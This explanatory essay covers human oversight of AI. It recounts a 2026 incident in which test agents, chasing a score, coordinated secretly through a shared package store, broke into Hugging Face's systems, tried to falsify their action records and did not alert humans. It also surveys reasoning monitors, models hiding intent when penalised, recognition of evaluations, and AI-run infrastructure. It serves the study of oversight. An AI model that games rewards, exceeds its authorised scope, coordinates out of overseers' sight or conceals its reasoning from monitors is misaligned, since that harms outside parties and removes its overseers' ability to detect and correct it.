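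This problem is more serious where the regulator can influence opinion directly, for example by choosing the news people see. A government or a recommendation system can then raise approval without improving anyone's life, and approval becomes an endogenous sensor. Surveying more people would not correct this. It would help to ask people what they want before the system affects them, and to compare them with similar people it has not reached. Measures such as illness and early death are less sensitive to changing tastes, though somebody still has to decide how much each matters.

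## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: overseeing AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while pursuing a test score much as Wiener's war-game machine pursued points. An *agent* here is a language model that carries out a many-step task by itself, using tools such as a command line. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which was using the test, ExploitGym, to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The instructions allowed the agents to exploit only one specified weakness per task, but the scoring accepted any correct answer.

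On 26 August, OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the incident, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own detailed account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's staff, with their monitoring tools, were the regulator, and the agents were within limits as long as they stayed inside an isolated test environment.

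### How the agents came to act together

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the agents shared a store of software packages and began leaving messages for one another there. METR counted about 1,200 agents using the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

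Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents were also wrong about how OpenAI would judge them. By METR's account, they soon found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they had read the research paper describing the test and expected a checker to reject such answers. OpenAI ran no such check, but hundreds of agents worked on fooling the checker they expected, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about it.

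Many of them recognised that this was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents alerted one.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff had noticed related behaviour several times.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
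|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using a message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | The behaviour continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the package store | OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it and closed the known weakness |
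| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the runs |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, staff already knew which test the activity came from, so they could have stopped it without needing further explanation.

The repair after 5 July failed for a different reason. OpenAI paused its cyber evaluations, fixed the package store and resumed on 7 July, but the leaders of its incident response had not grasped the significance of the messages between agents. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board by another method. OpenAI had trained some of them during the weeks when the earlier board existed, so the problem probably lay in the model's tendency to look for such channels as well as in the faulty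 software, and the repair addressed only the software.

### Stopping the agents

Hugging Face acted before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an AI-assisted anomaly-detection system had flagged the intrusion. The company closed the weakness, revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It used another AI model to reconstruct the intruders' steps from more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of days. The company still did not know which model the intruders ran on or who had started them.

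The company cut off the intruders' access on 13 July, about two days after the intrusion began. METR found that a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had already stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. It suspects that some outside process ended them, but could not identify it. Part of the recovery may therefore have been accidental.

On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Agents extending their control inside OpenAI's network triggered the alert on 19 July. They gained access to more of its systems before responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. At that point, responders had not yet seen any sign of a link to Hugging Face.

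OpenAI's link to the incident emerged on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day.

OpenAI had therefore stopped the test before it understood what had happened, but this was eight days after the attack began. Stopping the model everywhere took longer. The company reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, and on 25 July it ended training and use of the main one. On 29 July it found and shut down another saved version, which shows that even a simple stop requires a complete list of what is running.

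### What the explanations changed

In July, the accepted explanation was that the agents had been looking for answers to a test. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test, and Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August report still gives this explanation.

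METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By its classification, 97 sought information about the checker or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. For about 60 of the 100, the main aim was to understand the checker. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. If they are right, telling the agents truthfully how OpenAI scored the test might have removed the main reason for the attack, but hiding the answers better would not have.

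OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Broadly similar cheating became more common during the training runs that produced the main model. This suggests changing what training rewards, a repair that nobody could have worked out from the alert on 19 July.

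The explanations are still provisional. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months. Because many transcripts contained millions of words or word fragments, METR relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents made mistakes that people did not catch for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled its team.

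### Written reasoning as a sensor

METR could study motives because these models write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they act. Developers monitor this text because it may reveal a plan before any harm occurs. They can also use it to tell apart actions that look alike, such as downloading a file to install a tool and downloading it to find an answer.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI compared two automated monitors on a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks. The monitor with access to the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while the one that had access only to its actions caught 60%. When the researchers then penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it continued to cheat but no longer revealed the intention in its reasoning.

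A monitor's count alone cannot reveal such a change. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs and mentions it in 90 of them. After training with a penalty, the monitor finds only nine cases. The model may now cheat in only ten runs and mention it in nine, or it may still cheat in 100 but mention it in only nine.

For this reason, OpenAI's practice is to hide the reasoning from the automated graders that decide rewards in training. At least a fifth of the July agents METR studied showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions, which they expected the checker to read, but they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. METR thinks OpenAI's practice may explain the difference, but is not sure. As with Volkswagen's cars, the tampering targeted the evidence that seemed to determine the result.

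METR found falsified actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small tests and easy to spot, but more skilful changes might have escaped notice. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with METR's account.

Before July, OpenAI monitored models' reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and much less in research tests. It now aims to monitor every task that gives a model access to tools. The company claims its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but OpenAI made the claim after studying this failure.

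Reasoning can also be incomplete when nobody has penalised it. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI developer, put hints in the questions they gave to models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned this only about a quarter of the time. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable, meaning that its reasoning was less useful to a monitor for detecting misbehaviour.

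Wider monitoring may add to the problem. If engineers keep adjusting a model until the alarms stop, they may select one that writes less about its misconduct, even if no grader sees its reasoning.

### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%.

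AI models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, trained the model o3 not to break rules covertly, and the rate at which it did so in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also recognised tests more often after training, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use. OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models that produced these figures, and more capable models may well be better at spotting tests.

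Knowing they were taking a test led the July agents to study the paper that described it and to search for the supposed checker, and did not restrain them. An agent that knows it is being tested can therefore behave either better or worse than it would in ordinary use.

OpenAI later built a test of whether agents would break into systems outside their task. In preliminary results, this behaviour fell more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the same instructions and software as the versions customers use. That suggests the July conditions were unusually risky, but it does not show how often the behaviour occurs in real work, partly because the agents may recognise the new test too.

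### The pauses of August and September

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models it planned to release. The company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, two days after publishing its explanation.

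On 20 September an agent in another training run bypassed network restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

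In September OpenAI stopped after a much smaller breach than July's, and no outside company had to discover it first. But the breach came about three weeks after the largest training run resumed, so the August explanation and repairs had not been enough to keep agents inside their limits.

### Whether coarse signals were enough

One reading of the incident is that OpenAI had all the information it needed to prevent the attack. The alert of 27 June showed agents doing something they should not have been able to do, although it did not reveal the impossible tasks or the imaginary checker. If staff had stopped the test then, and not resumed it until they could explain the messages, the attack would probably not have happened. Stopping a test is also less disruptive than disconnecting a power station.

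OpenAI's new procedure follows this reasoning. Staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something serious. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. On the main message board in July, the number of agents posting grew from one to 53 in three hours, doubling about every 31 minutes. At that rate, the number would nearly quadruple during an hour's delay, which is manageable if the alarm comes when there are only a few agents.

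The other reading gives more weight to what actually happened. OpenAI's agents harmed outsiders before the company stopped them. Less than 13 hours after running their first commands on a Hugging Face machine, the agents had high-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's network. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but it could not undo the copying of private data and source code. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

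The June alert supports the view that coarse signals can justify stopping a system. The failed repair of 5 July shows that such signals were a poor guide to when it was safe to restart. OpenAI had closed the weakness it knew about, but it needed to understand why the agents kept looking for others.

The agents were also unusually easy to detect because they overloaded a shared service, created administrator accounts and filled a message board with their plans. A smaller group that exchanged only a few messages and avoided unusual traffic might not have set off any of the alarms OpenAI had in July. Staff would then have had to rely much more on the agents' written reasoning, and on the agents still being candid in it.

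## Human oversight of AI-run economies and infrastructure

OpenAI could stop its agents because no one outside the company depended on their work. But people depend on electricity, deliveries and benefit payments, so it matters how much of the work of providing them is done by AI and which decisions people still make.

### What AI runs now

No public register covers all such systems. The well-documented ones mostly do a narrow task within limits that people or ordinary software enforce.

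| Field | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | Since 2018, Google's neural networks have adjusted cooling equipment every few minutes | Engineers set safety limits and can take back control |
| Electricity trading | Tesla's Autobidder sells power from large batteries, including one in South Australia | Owners limit the risks; the market operator can overrule the schedule |
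| Share trading | Royal Bank of Canada's Aiden, launched in 2020, decides how to split up large orders | Clients and traders decide what to buy or sell |
| Warehouses | Amazon's DeepFleet, announced in 2025, routes robots | Workers pack goods and deal with breakdowns |
| Public benefits | A British government model flags applications for benefit advances that may be fraudulent | Officials decide the flagged cases |

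In grid control rooms, AI mainly forecasts demand, wind and sunshine. Conventional programs calculate which power stations should run, and staff handle emergencies, as they did in Spain in 2025.

Companies are also giving general-purpose agents broader tasks. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) devised a scale for how well organisations govern agents and used it to score 35 publicly described deployments. All 35 fell in the lowest band, although public descriptions may leave out some controls.

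### Losing the power to correct

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system rebelling. People steer all three partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly just because all three need human workers and customers. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national output, and consumer spending about 70%.

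A customer who stops buying bad coffee helps to correct a supply chain that she knows almost nothing about. If AI takes over most paid work and she loses her income, she loses that influence too. Likewise, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI labour will probably be too fast and complex for people to oversee closely, but their main argument doesn't depend on this. Even if the customer understood the coffee trade perfectly, she couldn't influence it this way without money to spend.

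This is a forecast, since Kulveit and colleagues acknowledged in January 2025 that individual people still guided most economic activity. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That progress could stop if a society in serious disorder stopped building chip factories. Governments could also redistribute income, though Kulveit and colleagues think people might then stay wealthy but lose their share of economic decisions.

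According to Chin and colleagues, people need to be able to set and reset goals to have control. They also need requisite variety and a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and the goals of any subsystems must fit their own. A delivery company, for example, can offer its drivers a bonus for punctual deliveries without controlling how they drive. People might steer AI systems in a similarly indirect way.

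They also distinguish what a system *can* do from what it *will* do. A powerful heater locked at half power can handle fewer cold nights than its design allows. Rules that keep an AI system in line with human goals often have the same effect, so a grid controller with strict limits may be easier to trust but worse at dealing with a storm.

### Ashby's law applied to fleets of agents

Telukunta and colleagues claim that Ashby's law makes unaided human oversight fail "mathematically, not managerially". They write the condition for successful oversight as

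*H*(*O*) ≥ *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*O*)

Here *H*(*A*) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour, *H*(*O*) is the variety of the oversight, measured as the entropy of the overseer's responses, and *H*(*A*|*O*) is the uncertainty about the behaviour that remains once the overseer's response is known. The right-hand side is the information that *A* and *O* share, and two variables can never share more information than either one contains. Every overseer therefore meets the condition, even a useless one such as a supervisor who approves everything, for whom both sides are zero.

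Their second condition is that human variety, multiplied by a gain *G* from tools such as automated triage, must at least equal the agents' variety. This one can fail, but whether it does depends on which differences between the agents' actions matter. Suppose a fleet of agents performs 10,000 kinds of action and its supervisor only ever needs to allow, delay or stop them. Three responses are enough, provided something can sort the actions correctly. The hard part is telling harmful actions from harmless ones, and the number of actions doesn't measure how hard that is.

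*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns the law into the design rule that an agent needs at least as much variety as its environment. No agent could meet that rule if it were taken literally, and an agent that books train tickets doesn't need to. The paper also describes cybernetics' *black-box principle*, that someone can learn enough to control a system by testing how its outputs respond to inputs. This principle supports the opposing view, that people can correct a system without understanding it.

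Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, is more careful. He argues that an occasional audit cannot keep up with agents that continually choose new courses of action, but calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". The recent papers therefore borrow a useful question from Ashby, whether the overseer has a suitable response to each kind of trouble, but they don't use his law to prove that human overseers must fail.

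### Watching outcomes and limiting actions

One reply to the argument is that overseers can judge a system's results without following its internal computations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. It does not require the reviewer to check every action.

Usable evidence can be hard to get even when every action is logged. In Janssen's example, one agent reads confidential information about a company deal and another sends messages to a trading desk. Both actions are permitted. A log of the two actions does not show whether the confidential information reached the traders. Keeping more logs of this kind would not help, because they do not record where the contents of the messages came from.

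Human oversight can also come too late. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish oversight from control, which acts before or during an operation, and think people too often confuse the two. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing actions afterwards is not enough if they are irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says emergency stops and rollbacks may also fail for such actions.

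Designers can make the overseer's task smaller by restricting what an AI system may do. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues for such restrictions using Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science. The theorem implies that no method can decide, for every program, whether the program will ever break a given rule about its behaviour. The paper concludes that designers must either restrict what programs can express or accept that analysis will miss some violations.

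A check at the moment of action can avoid part of this problem. A bank's software can refuse every payment above €10,000 without predicting what the agent will do next. But the agent could send ten payments of €9,000, so the bank also needs a daily limit. Somebody still has to anticipate which combinations of permitted actions are harmful.

Modular design limits how far a fault spreads. One agent's error can cause errors in others and spread through a whole fleet, much as each disconnected generator in Spain helped to disconnect the next. Dividing 1,000 agents into groups of 20 that share no memory or tools confines such a cascade to 20 agents, even if nobody has estimated how easily errors spread. The division fails if the groups are connected in a way that was overlooked, as OpenAI's agents were through their package store.

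Slower operation and staged release give people more time, but they cost money. To reduce the cost, *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests pausing only the steps that depend on a pending approval while the agent continues with unrelated work. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to discourage such restraints, because a firm that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Limits that apply to every firm would reduce that pressure.

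### Who checks the AI supervisor

Some answers are easier to check than to produce. Drawing up a timetable for 500 trains is hard, but a short program can confirm that no two trains use the same stretch of track at once. Many other answers have no such test. Participants in the survey behind *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reported 63.6% confidence that they could solve complex problems unaided and 59.1% confidence that they could check an AI system's answer. These figures measure confidence rather than accuracy, but they suggest that people don't find checking much easier than solving.

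Developers therefore use AI to check AI. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested language models as judges of other models' answers and varied the information given to the judges. In one example, an assistant answered that its sources did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge given only this answer found no error in three attempts. When it was also given the sources, it found a price range in one of them and flagged the error.

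On a larger set of such answers, the most capable judge scored 0.217 without the sources, while a mid-tier judge scored 0.336 with them. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. With only the most relevant 11% of the source material, the judges kept 98% of their ability to find errors.

Feedback from a poorly informed judge can make a model's answers worse. In an instruction-following test, a model's first answers met 84% of the constraints, but only 70% after it revised them using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the task. The revised answers met 87% when the model was simply told to revise, and 90% when it was given an accurate list of its failures.

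Kumar and colleagues used Ashby's theory to design the study, but only 32 of the 81 numerical predictions they drew from it and tested met the standard they had set in advance. Their measurements support their advice better than the theory does.

An AI supervisor also needs supervision, and so does whatever supervises it. Suppose one supervisor misses 10% of violations. Adding a second that independently misses 10% would reduce the total missed to 1%. But if half of the first supervisor's misses come from a blind spot that both share, the pair would miss 5.5%, and adding more supervisors with the same blind spot would never reduce the total below 5%. METR faced this risk when it used OpenAI's own model to read transcripts of the July attack.

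*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies chains in which weaker systems check stronger ones, and rates both with Elo scores, as in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about one point in eleven games. Smaller gaps between systems make each check easier but require more checks. In the paper's model of successive AI systems, the chance of keeping control falls exponentially with each generation. For example, if people had a 95% chance of controlling each new generation, they would have less than a 50% chance of controlling all of the first 14. The paper's experiments used fairly simple games, so they don't provide a realistic figure to use in place of 95%.

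Staff can test an AI supervisor without relying on another AI system, which would itself need checking. They could plant 300 known violations among the agents' actions. If the supervisor catches them all, it probably misses fewer than 1% of violations of that kind. Staff would learn little about violations that nobody thought to plant, and a capable supervisor might recognise the planted ones. Physical measurements, such as a grid's frequency, are harder to mistake, but they cover only some kinds of harm.

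### Skills that people stop using

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983. Operators whose machines do the routine work get little practice, yet must take over when something unusual happens. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents make this worse. People who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop reading them closely, and experienced programmers come to assume that code is correct because it passed its tests.

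The most discussed evidence comes from four Polish endoscopy centres, where doctors began using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found such growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

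The study did not assign patients at random, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections to it. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly. A better test would compare doctors' skill after using AI with the skill the same doctors would have had if they had never used it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect this way, and calls the evidence for a loss of skill "nascent".

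AI may also keep people from learning a skill. Anthropic researchers randomly assigned 52 software engineers to do a coding task with or without an AI assistant. According to Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest*, those with the assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz, while the others averaged 67%. The group with the assistant did particularly badly at diagnosing errors, which overseers of AI-written code have to do.

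The World Economic Forum article *The oversight paradox* recommends that people regularly practice without the AI system, as pilots do without the autopilot. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating overseers and having agents pause at important points in a way that makes people think. These measures help more with routine skills than with rare emergencies, for which staff would need to practice on simulated failures.

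### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in the electricity supply and systems that assess people's claims to public benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design such a system so that its overseers can:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies
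- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a safe halt

Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act therefore requires overseers to have some understanding, but they can know when a system is unreliable without being able to explain its internal computations.

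The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties beyond the August 2026 date that Telukunta and colleagues give. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including electricity and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a warning by the legal scholar Fink that an overseer could become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented. Requiring a stop button and a trained operator by law doesn't ensure that the operator will recognise when to press it.

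### An electricity market run by AI

Suppose an AI system runs a region's electricity market. Every five minutes it decides how much each power station should produce and sets one price for all of them. Demand is 1,000 megawatts (MW), and the sellers make these offers:

| Seller | Capacity | Offer per megawatt-hour | Output the AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | 400 MW | €0 | 400 MW |
| Gas station A | 500 MW | €60 | 500 MW |
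| Gas station B | 500 MW | €90 | 100 MW |

The price is €90, the offer of the most expensive station in use. At the prices the sellers offered, an hour's electricity costs 500 × 60 + 100 × 90, or €39,000.

An overseer can check that this is the cheapest schedule without knowing how the AI found it. Let *p* be the price, *D* the demand, and *c* and *K* each seller's offer and capacity. No schedule that meets demand can cost less than

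*pD* − Σ max(*p* − *c*, 0) × *K*

With *p* at €90, this is 90,000 − 36,000 − 15,000, which is also €39,000. In a real market, start-up costs and limited power-line capacity can leave a gap between this minimum and the cost of the best possible schedule, but the calculation still gives an upper limit on how much money the AI could be wasting.

The check assumes the offers reflect real costs. The wind farm and station A can supply only 900 MW between them, so the region needs station B whatever it charges. If B's owner raises its offer to €300, the schedule still passes the check, but buyers pay €300,000 an hour instead of €90,000. If the sellers also use AI, they may raise prices without anyone planning it. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) found in simulations that pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

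Officials who know the price of gas could notice the problem and cap the market price at €150. They could do this without knowing how the seller's software works, but they would need to forecast costs. If higher gas prices raised B's real cost to €180, its owner would lose money at €150 and might withdraw, leaving the region 100 MW short.

Something similar happened in Australia in June 2022. Fuel costs were high, a price cap came into force, and many generators withdrew their offers. The market operator suspended the market for over a week and told power stations directly what to produce.

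Suspending the AI in this example is safe only if something else can balance supply and demand. If the last schedule stays in place, the grid's separate frequency controllers can raise station B's output. Station B has 400 MW to spare, so if demand rises by 20 MW a minute, staff have about 20 minutes to take over. They could then call on stations from a list ordered by price. But the staff would need practice, and the frequency controllers would have to work without the AI.

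Other failures give no useful signal in time. Suppose the region also has a reservoir, and the AI relies heavily on it to generate electricity because the water is free. Prices stay low and the lights stay on until the reservoir runs dry in winter, when it is too late to build a power station. Officials need a forecast of rain and demand, or a minimum water level based on past dry years.

The AI could also pursue the wrong goal efficiently. If electricity runs short and the AI minimises financial losses, it will cut off homes before a factory that would lose more money per hour without power. If data centres can outbid households, the cheapest schedule may serve the data centres first. Kulveit and colleagues fear this on a larger scale: the market would work as designed but respond less to people. Checking the schedule more carefully would not show whether people should accept either result.

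The corrections in this market therefore make different demands on the people responsible:

| What people need | Corrections |
|---|---|
| Outcome data and a safe way to halt | Suspend the AI when frequency or supply goes outside its limits; restore an earlier version if outages rise after an update |
| Prediction | Keep enough water for winter; set a price cap that does not drive sellers away; decide whether it is safe to restart the AI after a failure |
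| People who can judge the goal | Decide who loses power first; decide whether data centres may outbid homes; decide how much to pay for fewer blackouts |
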